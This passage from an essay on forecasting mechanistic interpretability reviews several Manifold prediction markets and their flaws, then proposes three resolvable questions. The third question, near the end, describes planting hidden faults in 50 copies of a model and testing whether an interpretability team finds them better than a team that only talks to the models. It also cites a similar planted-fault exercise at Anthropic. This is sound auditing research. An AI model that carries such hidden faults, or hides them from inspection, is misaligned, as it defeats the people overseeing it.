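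The price on Manifold was 30% when 781 people had traded. It fell to 26%, then 20%, and had fallen to 11% with 802 traders by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky excludes any account in which a language model turns out to use a known method, so the decline does not mean that traders expected few explanations. His exclusions include linear regression and nearest-neighbour matching, which classifies a new case by finding similar old ones. The lookup that Gao and Gao found in November, in which a model copies the label of a similar sentence, looks much like nearest-neighbour matching. The first grade 3 account of how models learn from examples in a prompt would therefore probably not qualify.

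Yudkowsky will decide the market's outcome himself, and he sold his own shares to avoid a conflict of interest. But traders had trouble finding out what would persuade him. When one asked for the simplest ability whose explanation would count, he suggested talking like a person. Another trader wondered what would happen if language models consisted entirely of a dozen known methods in a new arrangement. If so, researchers could explain a whole model and the market might still resolve to no.

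Only one of the forecasts collected here has reached its resolution date. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) refers to a list that Nanda published in December 2022. The list showed existing work on 12 of the 200 problems when the market opened in July 2023, and on 29 on 1 January 2025. The market resolved at 14%. At that pace, about 12 problems a year, the remaining 171 would take until the late 2030s.

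The result is less informative than it looks. The market's title refers to solved problems, but its rules count any problem with existing work, even if it is unsolved. The count also depended on people remembering to update a shared table. The market had only eight traders, so its price was hardly a measure of expert opinion.

Manifold's market on GPT-2, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, also had eight traders and stood at 33%. It resolves only when researchers broadly agree that they understand the model completely, so the 33% doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 is understood. Because the market can never resolve as "no", traders who bet against it can't win even if they're right. One trader pointed this out and suggested replacing the question.

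The Manifold market *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* has a different weakness. Its traders could not tell what a submodule was. One asked whether a part that works out the date two weeks from now would be complex enough. Another expected most of a network to contribute a little to every task, so a part large enough to do the task would include nearly the whole network.

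### Three questions that someone could settle

A good forecasting question needs a fixed list of cases, a deadline, an independent test and the possibility of a "no" answer. It should also allow time for corrections. Nanda says his paper on a universal algorithm for grokked networks needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and adds, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure." Three questions would meet these conditions.

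1. **How many of the five milestones still waiting at grade 3 will have an explanation by 31 December 2028?** Before anyone starts, a panel names one behaviour for each, such as DQN's choice of moves in Breakout. A network of the same design may stand in for one whose weights are secret. An explanation counts if it correctly predicts the results of at least 80 of 100 interventions and new inputs that an outside team chooses after publication. The outside team has until the end of 2029.
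2. **For what percentage of ordinary prompts can researchers explain a chatbot's answer?** In January 2028 an outside group draws 200 prompts at random from a public collection of conversations and picks the most capable model with downloadable weights. Researchers have six months to predict how changing internal steps will alter each answer. A prompt counts if they do clearly better than people who see only the prompt and the original answer.
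3. **Can interpretability find most of the faults in a leading model by the end of 2027?** An outside group trains a different hidden fault into each of 50 copies and mixes them with 50 unaltered ones. One team can inspect the models' internals and a second, equally skilled team can only talk to them. The answer is yes if the first team identifies more than 25 faults, raises a false alarm on no more than five unaltered copies, and finds at least ten faults more than the second team.

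The constant-rate estimate gives a starting forecast for the first question. Each milestone has about a 17% chance of an explanation within two years, so the expected number is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-5 \times 2 \times 0.0916} \approx 60\%$$

That chance is 28% at the lowest plausible rate and 86% at the highest. The forecast should probably be lower, since most of the six explanations used to estimate the rate have never been tested so strictly. Researchers may also never try to explain DQN, and a prize for explaining it would change the odds more than any refinement of the statistics.

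The second question measures the explained share, and drawing the prompts at random keeps researchers from choosing ones they can already explain. Asking the question again every two years about the best model then available would show whether the share is rising.

The third supplies a known total number of faults, which Amodei's goal lacks. His essay describes a smaller exercise of the same kind at Anthropic, in which one team planted a fault and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own in training, so a "no" would be more informative than a "yes".
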